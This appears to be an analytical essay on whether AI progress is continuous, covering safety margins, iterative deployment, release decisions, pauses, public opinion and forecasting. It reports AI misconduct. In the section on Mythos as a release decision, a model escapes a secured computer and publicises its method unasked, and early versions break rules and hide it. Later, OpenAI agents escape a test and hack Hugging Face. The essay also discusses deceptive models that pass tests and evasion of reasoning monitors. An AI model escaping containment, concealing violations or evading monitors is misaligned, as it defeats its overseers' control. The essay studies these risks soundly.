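Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out a plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan rests partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability rises fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If that is right, safety researchers can prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. They can also test their methods on current models and find flaws early. The plan would probably fail if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete, because nobody would have foreseen every major problem.

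The assumption is that capability grows smoothly with research effort, not necessarily with time. If AI took over much of AI research, several years' worth of progress could arrive in a few months. A chart of capability by date would show a jump, but a chart of capability against research effort might not. Shah and colleagues consider such a speed-up plausible and accept that people would then have very little time to react. They say AI would also have to do much of the safety work, so that it speeds up too. This is a weak point in the plan, because a program can check whether code runs faster but usually can't check whether a safety argument is sound. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

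Shah and colleagues argue that broad jumps are unlikely because thousands of researchers work on many separate parts of the problem. If the parts depend on each other, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternatives, many small gains average out. They also cite a study that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. They searched the research on emergent abilities and found only a few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. In two of these cases, involving GPT-3 and GPT-4, the newer model had used roughly ten times as much computing power or more.

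They acknowledge some gaps in this evidence. Researchers often find the smooth measure only after an ability has appeared, which is too late to help a company forecast it. Users may also discover a better way to run a model after its release, giving everyone abilities the company never tested. The added software that lifted GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large that effect can be. The bottleneck argument also has a problem, because removing the last bottleneck could have a large effect.

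Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. By "too large" they mean a model going from complete failure to reliable success in one step. Mythos Preview came close to this on one task, building working attacks on the Firefox browser, which Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to do.

The condition about generality is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a spike in one skill can defeat a particular safeguard. Shah and colleagues reason that such a spike does limited harm because the model's other weaknesses still hold it back. But AI companies watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out, and GPT-6 Astra's unexpected gain in solving problems without writing out its reasoning weakened that safeguard.

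### What a six-month margin can absorb

A framework can allow for surprises by requiring action before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose that the frontier gains 14 points a year on an index like the ECI, that models become dangerous at 167, and that a company needs six months to build the safeguards. Six months of progress is seven points, so the company starts work when a model scores 160. The table shows what happens if the trend predicted a score of exactly 160 for the newest model, but it scored higher.

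| Jump | Score | Months of progress gained at once | Time left to build safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 0 | 6 months |
| 3 points | 163 | 2.6 | 3.4 months |
| 6 points | 166 | 5.1 | 0.9 months |
| 12 points | 172 | 10.3 | None; the model is 4.3 months past the threshold |

After a 3-point jump, the company has to do six months of work in three and a half, or hold back the next model until it has finished. A 6-point jump leaves less than four weeks for the same work. With a 12-point jump, the company gets no warning before it has built the dangerous model. It can still keep the model from the public, but its own staff already have it.

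The table assumes the company tests the model at exactly the right moment. If it tests every three months, ordinary progress uses up 3.5 points of the margin between tests. A model that scores 159.9 sets off no alarm, and with a 3-point jump the next one scores 166.4, which leaves about two weeks before the threshold. With a 6-point jump, it scores 169.4 and is already past the threshold. The largest jump the margin can absorb is the margin minus the ordinary gain between tests. Here that is 3.5 points, or three months of progress.

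Measurement error or faster progress can also use up the margin without a jump. ECI scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so a model that scores 160 may really be at 163. At 28 points a year, a seven-point margin lasts only three months.

With tests every three months, the company would need a margin of 15.5 points, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate, to absorb a 12-point jump. If progress then stayed steady, the company would impose strict safeguards on its customers more than a year before they were necessary. Shah and colleagues argue that less predictable progress requires wider margins, and that at some point adequate protection becomes too burdensome.

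Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's own trend, so it belongs near the 6-point row. Epoch AI estimates that the model's hacking skills were seven months ahead of the field, which would use up the whole margin. But real frameworks set a separate threshold for each danger, and a general index is a poor guide to any single danger.

### GPT-2 and OpenAI's change of view

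Besides testing, many developers rely on iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that lessons from each can improve the next. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied this practice to steady progress. The company wrote that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

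If AGI will arrive in one leap, a developer can learn little about it from current models and can only practice by handling weak systems as though they were dangerous. If AGI will arrive gradually, the best preparation is to release the current model and see how people use and misuse it. Shah and colleagues add that millions of users are likely to find abilities that a company's own staff missed.

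OpenAI's example of the older approach was GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In the 2025 post, OpenAI described this staged release as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a blunter wording that called the caution "disproportionate", which differs from the current text on OpenAI's page.

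Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* summarises his argument that the staged release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed it. Brundage also worried that a company that treats past caution as a mistake because nothing went wrong may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it slows down.

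Brundage is right about the history, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps over nine months and watched for misuse at each step. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was excessive, since nobody knew in February 2019 what would happen. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's new view fits its commercial strategy. That doesn't make the view wrong, but a company that earns money from releases has a reason to believe they are good for safety.

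OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky for general use, and it may then restrict them to trusted users or release only tools the AI has made. It also warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for systems trained in other ways. In an earlier statement about AGI, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks began to outweigh the benefits.

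### The "first critical try" and the "sharp left turn"

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people have to align a powerful AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend, on the "first critical try". A try is critical when the AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Developers can run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky thinks the lessons will fail once an AI is that capable. Developers can catch and correct a weak model that cheats, but a much stronger one might recognise a test, behave well until it ends, and produce the same results as a model with good intentions.

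The same year, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a mechanism he called the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities at some point to start working well across many new fields, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not carry over. He argues that false beliefs lead to failures in any field, which push the AI to correct them. If it is wrong about engineering, for example, the machines it builds fail. Nothing similar pushes its goals towards what people want. Soares compares this with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. The general intelligence that evolved allowed humans to reach the Moon, but they also used it to invent contraception, which lets them avoid having descendants.

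Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that researchers can study the important failures, such as deception, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it could overpower people. That year Victoria Krakovna and other researchers at DeepMind divided Soares's "sharp left turn" argument into separate claims. The turn is a catastrophe only if an AI's capabilities generalise widely, the alignment methods that worked before fail as this happens, and people cannot step in.

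The researcher Quintin Pope criticized the comparison with evolution in 2023. Evolution shaped human genes, but each person learns from experience, so evolution had little direct influence on what people came to want. AI developers directly shape what a network learns and can keep doing so as its abilities grow. Pope's argument weakens the analogy but doesn't show that training will produce the goals developers want, since a model can learn to satisfy its trainers without sharing their aims.

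Shah and colleagues respond to older essays in which Yudkowsky listed forces that could make AI leap ahead, including sudden insights and AI that improves itself. They agree that self-improvement could make progress extremely fast, but not that capability would jump relative to the computing power and research effort behind it. This answers only part of Yudkowsky's case. Even if capability rises smoothly, it reaches a point where a failure becomes irreversible, and the step across that point could be small. It then matters whether a model just past the point behaves like one just short of it, which smooth benchmark scores can't show.

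OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model's persistence led to new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, and it did learn from the failures without much harm. But, as Yudkowsky would expect, a new ability had brought failures that tests designed for earlier models did not catch, and the company could learn from them only because this try was not critical.

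Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid a critical try by never giving AI unchecked power. In *AGI is not a milestone* they argue that businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons, as it has with self-driving cars. Anthropic's experience suggests that incentives can also weaken oversight. As Mythos Preview proved more reliable than earlier models, staff used it more widely, often with more powerful tools and less frequent checks.

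Christiano has since become more alarmed. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in late 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. He can still believe that progress is continuous, because smooth progress can be too fast for people to learn from each step.

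### Mythos Preview as a release decision

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but it states in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its formal risk assessment, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that automates research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It held the model back mainly because of hacking, and relied on its own judgement about that risk. Under the formal thresholds alone, it could have released the model to everyone.

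Project Glasswing was a middle course between release and secrecy. Defenders could start fixing software before attackers had a model of the same strength, and Anthropic could build better filters in the meantime. Its monitoring software flagged suspicious requests from partners but did not block them, so that security teams could work freely. Holding Mythos back hurt Anthropic commercially. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's article, quotes an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that by withholding the model from February to June the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

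The filters that made the June release possible were deliberately too broad. For years Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Then it tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. The model beat specialised programs, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Anthropic was no longer confident in the narrow filter, so it set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The broader filters are in effect another kind of safety margin, one that allows for abilities nobody has found yet.

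Anthropic reported that, across all subjects, the filters sent less than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on any request) in more than 1,000 hours of trying, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began storing all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

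Release decisions protect the public, but staff use a new model first. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos would be very capable, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour review before letting employees use it widely. Serious problems still appeared. In one test of a version already available to staff, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer. It escaped, gained broad internet access and emailed a researcher as instructed. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke rules and appeared to hide it.

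Anthropic saw these incidents only in earlier versions and considered the final model its best-aligned yet, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The company explained that a careful, expert mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire experts for harder climbs. A jump in capability can therefore raise the risk even if the model's behaviour improves.

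### Research tests that no longer worked

Anthropic had for some time used a set of automated tests to check whether its models could speed up AI research. Failure was informative, because a model that couldn't do these tasks probably couldn't automate research either. Success showed much less. By April 2026 the models were succeeding at nearly everything:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reference score (expert's working time) |
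|---|---|---|---|
| Making a small, heavily used program faster | 190 times | 399 times | 300 times (40 hours) |
| Making language-model training faster | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) |
| Forecasting a series of numbers (error; lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a new compiler, which translates code for a computer | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

The tests had lost most of their usefulness through steady progress before Mythos Preview arrived. Opus 4.6 had already passed the reference score for training speed many times over, and it reached 427 times on the first test with experimental supporting software. By the time of the jump, the tests could no longer show how close a model was to the threshold.

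Anthropic had to rely on weaker evidence. Its trend measure was noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports were subjective. In a survey of 18 employees, four thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher or engineer after three more months' work on its supporting software. The company based its final judgment mainly on a senior official's impression, from daily use, that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially experienced ones. Anthropic held this judgment "with less confidence than for any prior model" and acknowledged that outsiders could not easily check what it was based on.

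The threshold is demanding. Under the version of the policy in force that April, a model could cross it either by doubling the pace of progress or by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Gains from hiring more people or buying more computers do not count. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest threshold for AI research further away, at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

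METR's autumn estimate shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. If only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI is counted, Anthropic's pace was about 1.8 times that of a year earlier. That is just short of a doubling, but the plausible range, about 1.2 to 2.6, includes values on both sides of it. The speed-up compared with using no AI is probably larger, because Anthropic was already using AI a year earlier. METR's estimate also came about a year after the faster rate began, and a threshold that the company can check only afterwards gives little warning of a jump.

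### Pauses and waiting periods

In the second half of 2026, both companies slowed parts of their work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought companies still had not used the time to build serious preventative controls.

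OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training. It also built a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for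 research that makes later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

These delays are short compared with the worked example. If the whole field stopped for six weeks, it would forgo 1.6 points on the index. A 14-day stop would forgo about half a point, and one as long as OpenAI's 11-day delay slightly less. A delay at one company has a smaller effect because research continues elsewhere, and Anthropic also continued its own smaller-scale work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

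Amodei called the same six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because six weeks may use up much of Anthropic's lead over rivals without delaying the field by more than a few days. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. It doubts that America can slow down for that long alone, since America's lead over China is much shorter.

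Verification is a separate problem. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can audit the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article does find one reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research.

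The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Anthropic chose its six-week delay before training began, when it could not know whether the next model would be above the trend. The 14-day wait starts once the model exists, so staff can test for a jump before the model helps to build its successor. The 14-day wait is therefore the better protection against surprises, if staff have tests that can detect a jump. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a set capability level are developed, which ties the delay to what a model can do. Amodei has proposed a similar rule, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

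### Which measures still work after a jump

Iterative deployment helps only if the next model is similar enough to the current one for the lessons to transfer. Tests on a fixed schedule work only if dangerous abilities grow slowly between tests, and safeguards timed by forecasts work only if the forecasts are roughly right. Narrow filters depend on a list of known dangers, so they protect poorly against an ability that nobody expected. Reading a model's written reasoning works only while the model has to write out the reasoning that matters.

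Other measures help whether or not progress is steady, because they don't depend on predicting the next model. A company can test each model before its own staff use it, keep it off the internet during training, guard its weights, limit who has access and log what it does. Shah and colleagues treat such controls as a second line of defence and recommend handling the AI the way security teams would handle an untrusted insider. The controls should limit harm even if the model has bad goals.

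Outside testers and auditors can also help in either case, but only if a bad result has consequences. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that failing a test or audit will have any consequences. He has similar doubts about evaluators who work inside the companies, because firms that promised them the same access as employees have withheld some of it to protect trade secrets.

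Controls that don't rely on forecasts still have limits, because engineers design them against opponents of a certain skill. The version of Mythos that got out of its secured computer overcame barriers its testers had set up. Such controls should be strongest when a company builds them for a model much more capable than the one it expects, but that is also when they look most like a waste of money. Extra time helps with this work whether progress is steady or not. In the worked example, a company that finishes its safeguards six months early could handle a 6-point jump with time to spare, while one that waits for the alarm at 160 would have less than a month.

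## How such releases have moved public and political debate

Outside pressure also affects how long a company delays a model and how much it spends on safeguards. In 2026 that pressure could come from voters, officials, investors or professional forecasters, and these groups reacted very differently to Claude Mythos in the spring and GPT-6 Astra in September. Investors sold cybersecurity shares after the leak, and the US government restricted access in June. The forecasting group AI Futures Project made its biggest forecast change only in November, in response to a report rather than a new model. Americans' general view of AI barely changed in the months around the Mythos release.

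### The public

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, is the release most likely to have changed American opinion. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% two weeks after the launch and 52% in August 2023.

Pew asked 3,488 adults the same question in late June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026), and the polling firm SSRS (2026) gives the result as 52% again. Eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, overall concern was no higher than in the summer of 2023, although concern among young adults had kept climbing (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The earlier rise can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that May hundreds of researchers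 and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36% in a YouGov survey that ended in December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. Models improved enormously over those twenty months, so better models don't automatically raise this fear.

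Concern about AI ending humanity rose again after March 2025 among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 61% in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives it was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. Both groups had seen the same releases, so the releases alone can't explain the split.

The best evidence on Mythos comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The first round ended on 20 March, six days before the leak. The second ran from 16 June, a week after Anthropic released Fable 5, to 19 July. About 1,300 people took part in each round, and 1,241 took part in both.

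| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes are small enough to be chance. Attention did not rise either. In the summer, 23% had heard "a great deal" about AI, down from 27% in the spring. The survey did detect a real shift on data centres, so it would probably have detected a large Mythos effect on general opinion. But it had no comparison group of people who had never heard of Mythos, so something else could have pushed opinion the other way and hidden an effect.

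Other polls suggest that most of the souring on AI came before Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the same survey, a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Six months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 53% expecting more harm than good. Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra all came out between the two surveys.

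Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had cooled after two years of improvement. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults in that survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. A yearly survey can't separate the effect of a release in April from that of layoffs in January. A single survey with no earlier round can't either, even if it is well timed. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, after the leak and before the official announcement, and 47% felt concerned about advances in AI. That figure would be a useful baseline if YouGov had asked the same question in the same way a few weeks later.

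Polls taken in the weeks after OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September are hard to attribute to the model. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. That was the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March, but only three points above August. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming a similar number in August, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points.

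The same month, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of extinction. Another researcher at the company, Evan Hubinger, put that risk above 10% within a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down.

Question wording affected poll results more than any release did. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Two other September polls, by Quinnipiac and Politico, asked about the same fear. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives Politico's detailed results.

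| Survey | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The difference between the first and last rows does not by itself show that fear nearly tripled in a summer, because a person can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* made this objection to YouGov's question too. "How concerned are you" could ask how worried a person is given how probable the outcome seems, or how bad they think the outcome would be.

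Public support for pausing or slowing AI development depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause when the alternative was to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

Fear of AI is also a poor measure of its political importance to voters. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

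### The break-in at Hugging Face and the midterm campaign

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and neither company knew at first. Because this incident had a victim, its effect differs in kind from that of a product launch. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wondered why Hubinger's warning drew such a strong reaction when insiders had said similar things for years. He suggested, as a guess, that the reason might be its timing, soon after the break-in, or the oddly cheerful exclamation mark in Hubinger's post. The polls can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because the resignation, the calls for a slowdown and Astra's launch all followed it within weeks. Annenberg's second round is the cleaner evidence on Mythos because it ended on 19 July, too early to reflect much of the reaction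 to the break-in.

The campaign for the November midterm elections gave people other reasons to dislike AI, especially the data centres that supply its computing power. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center tied the rise in opposition to a summer of protests and noted that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from October, describes data centres as prominent in major races. In that article, a truck driver worries about self-driving trucks taking his job and a science teacher complains that the president won't regulate, but neither mentions a particular model.

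### Governments

British officials first responded to Mythos Preview by testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates models but doesn't license them, published results in April and May. Ten days after the model was announced, Renbarger (2026) wrote in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* that the "Mythos moment" could change the mood on regulation in the United States.

The strongest American action was the export controls of 12 June, which came nine weeks after the model was announced but only three days after its public release. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. The government acted as if the model were a strategic asset, since one that feared the model itself would have had reason to restrict it for everyone. The leaked draft had warned in March that such models would help attackers outpace defenders, so the authorities had a reason to act well before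 the public could use one.

No compulsory checks were in place when Astra was released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American review that OpenAI's president cited was voluntary, and that the reviewers said they had no power to approve models in advance. The European Union had no pre-release check. OpenAI's judgement that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking therefore triggered the company's safeguards but no government safeguards.

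American politicians responded in September, mostly with proposals, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington where Sanders, a progressive, appeared alongside Steve Bannon, the right-wing former Trump adviser, to call for tighter control. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

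Neither party had a clear advantage with the public on AI. In a Fox News survey of 17–20 April, days after the Mythos announcement, 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans. Fox News (2026) treats that gap as within the margin of error. In October, Associated Press-NORC pollsters still found that few Americans gave either party an advantage, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

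### Markets

The timing of a reaction is clearer in share prices than in opinion polls. Fortune published its story about the leak late on Thursday 26 March, after American stock exchanges had closed, and shares in cybersecurity companies then fell. Economists compare the change in a company's share price over a day or two with the change in the wider market, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. They use a short period so that fewer other events can affect the price.

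A share price reflects expected profits, though, and the leak could have raised or lowered those. Security companies might lose work if a model could find flaws more cheaply, or gain customers if attackers got the same model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that received Mythos Preview, later claimed that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. That could hurt a firm that bills for such tests and help one that can use the model before its rivals. Investors on 27 March also had no benchmark scores, just a draft announcement and a spokesperson's phrase, so their selling is evidence of how they took Anthropic's warning but weak evidence of what the model could do.

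Longer-term spending doesn't follow single releases closely. By 30 March, before the official announcement, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. Revenue has been a more useful signal because it builds up over many customers and several models, while a one-day fall in security companies' shares may be over before anyone has tested the product. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion a year in September, compared with the $38 billion that the *AI 2027* scenario had forecast for the leading company at that point.

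### Forecasters and researchers

The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote that scenario, updated its forecasts three times in 2026. One milestone it uses is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

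| Update | Timing | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | After the Mythos leak, before the announcement | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| 16 August | Four months after Mythos Preview | Forecasts became "slightly shorter" |
| 10 November | After METR's report on Anthropic | All the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 |

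Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One estimate in that update did change because of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had drawn much less public notice than Mythos. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after four months of evidence about Mythos. They had meanwhile added programmers' productivity gains and company revenue to METR's time horizons as ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, because people disagreed about what horizon would be long enough.

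The November change was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on the change. From the report's findings, the group calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

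Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and the dates differ a good deal. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use data from one company, and the group warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

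The update came from METR's measurements of a year of progress, not from any single release. Those measurements included models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, adding these models raises the estimated speed-up of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasters could see only part of this progress from the public releases.

Mowshowitz also thinks the forecasters were late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz replied to the November update by asking whether people had really needed METR to believe what the companies were saying. But he worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

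Naam draws the opposite lesson, that forecasters should trust data from real work over extended trend lines. His comparison uses OpenAI's and Google's figures but hardly any of Anthropic's, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed data. METR's conclusion is about Anthropic, so Naam's evidence can't show that METR was wrong.

On 24 October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

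In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard was 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate, as most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

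He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he and others often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new one. He had also treated a rise in scores from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He doesn't blame a surprising model for the misses, but a single release may explain one of them. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April, the month Mythos Preview was released, and Naam puts that model's horizon at four hours.

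### The accusation of hype

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos to sell it. The company had warned of unprecedented risks and set up a defensive programme worth more than $100 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched Mythos on many cybersecurity tests, and its release caused no catastrophe. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and warnings that a model is dangerous can make it look impressive. The leaked files that Nolan described partly support this suspicion. They included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude abilities, part of Anthropic's drive to sell to large companies.

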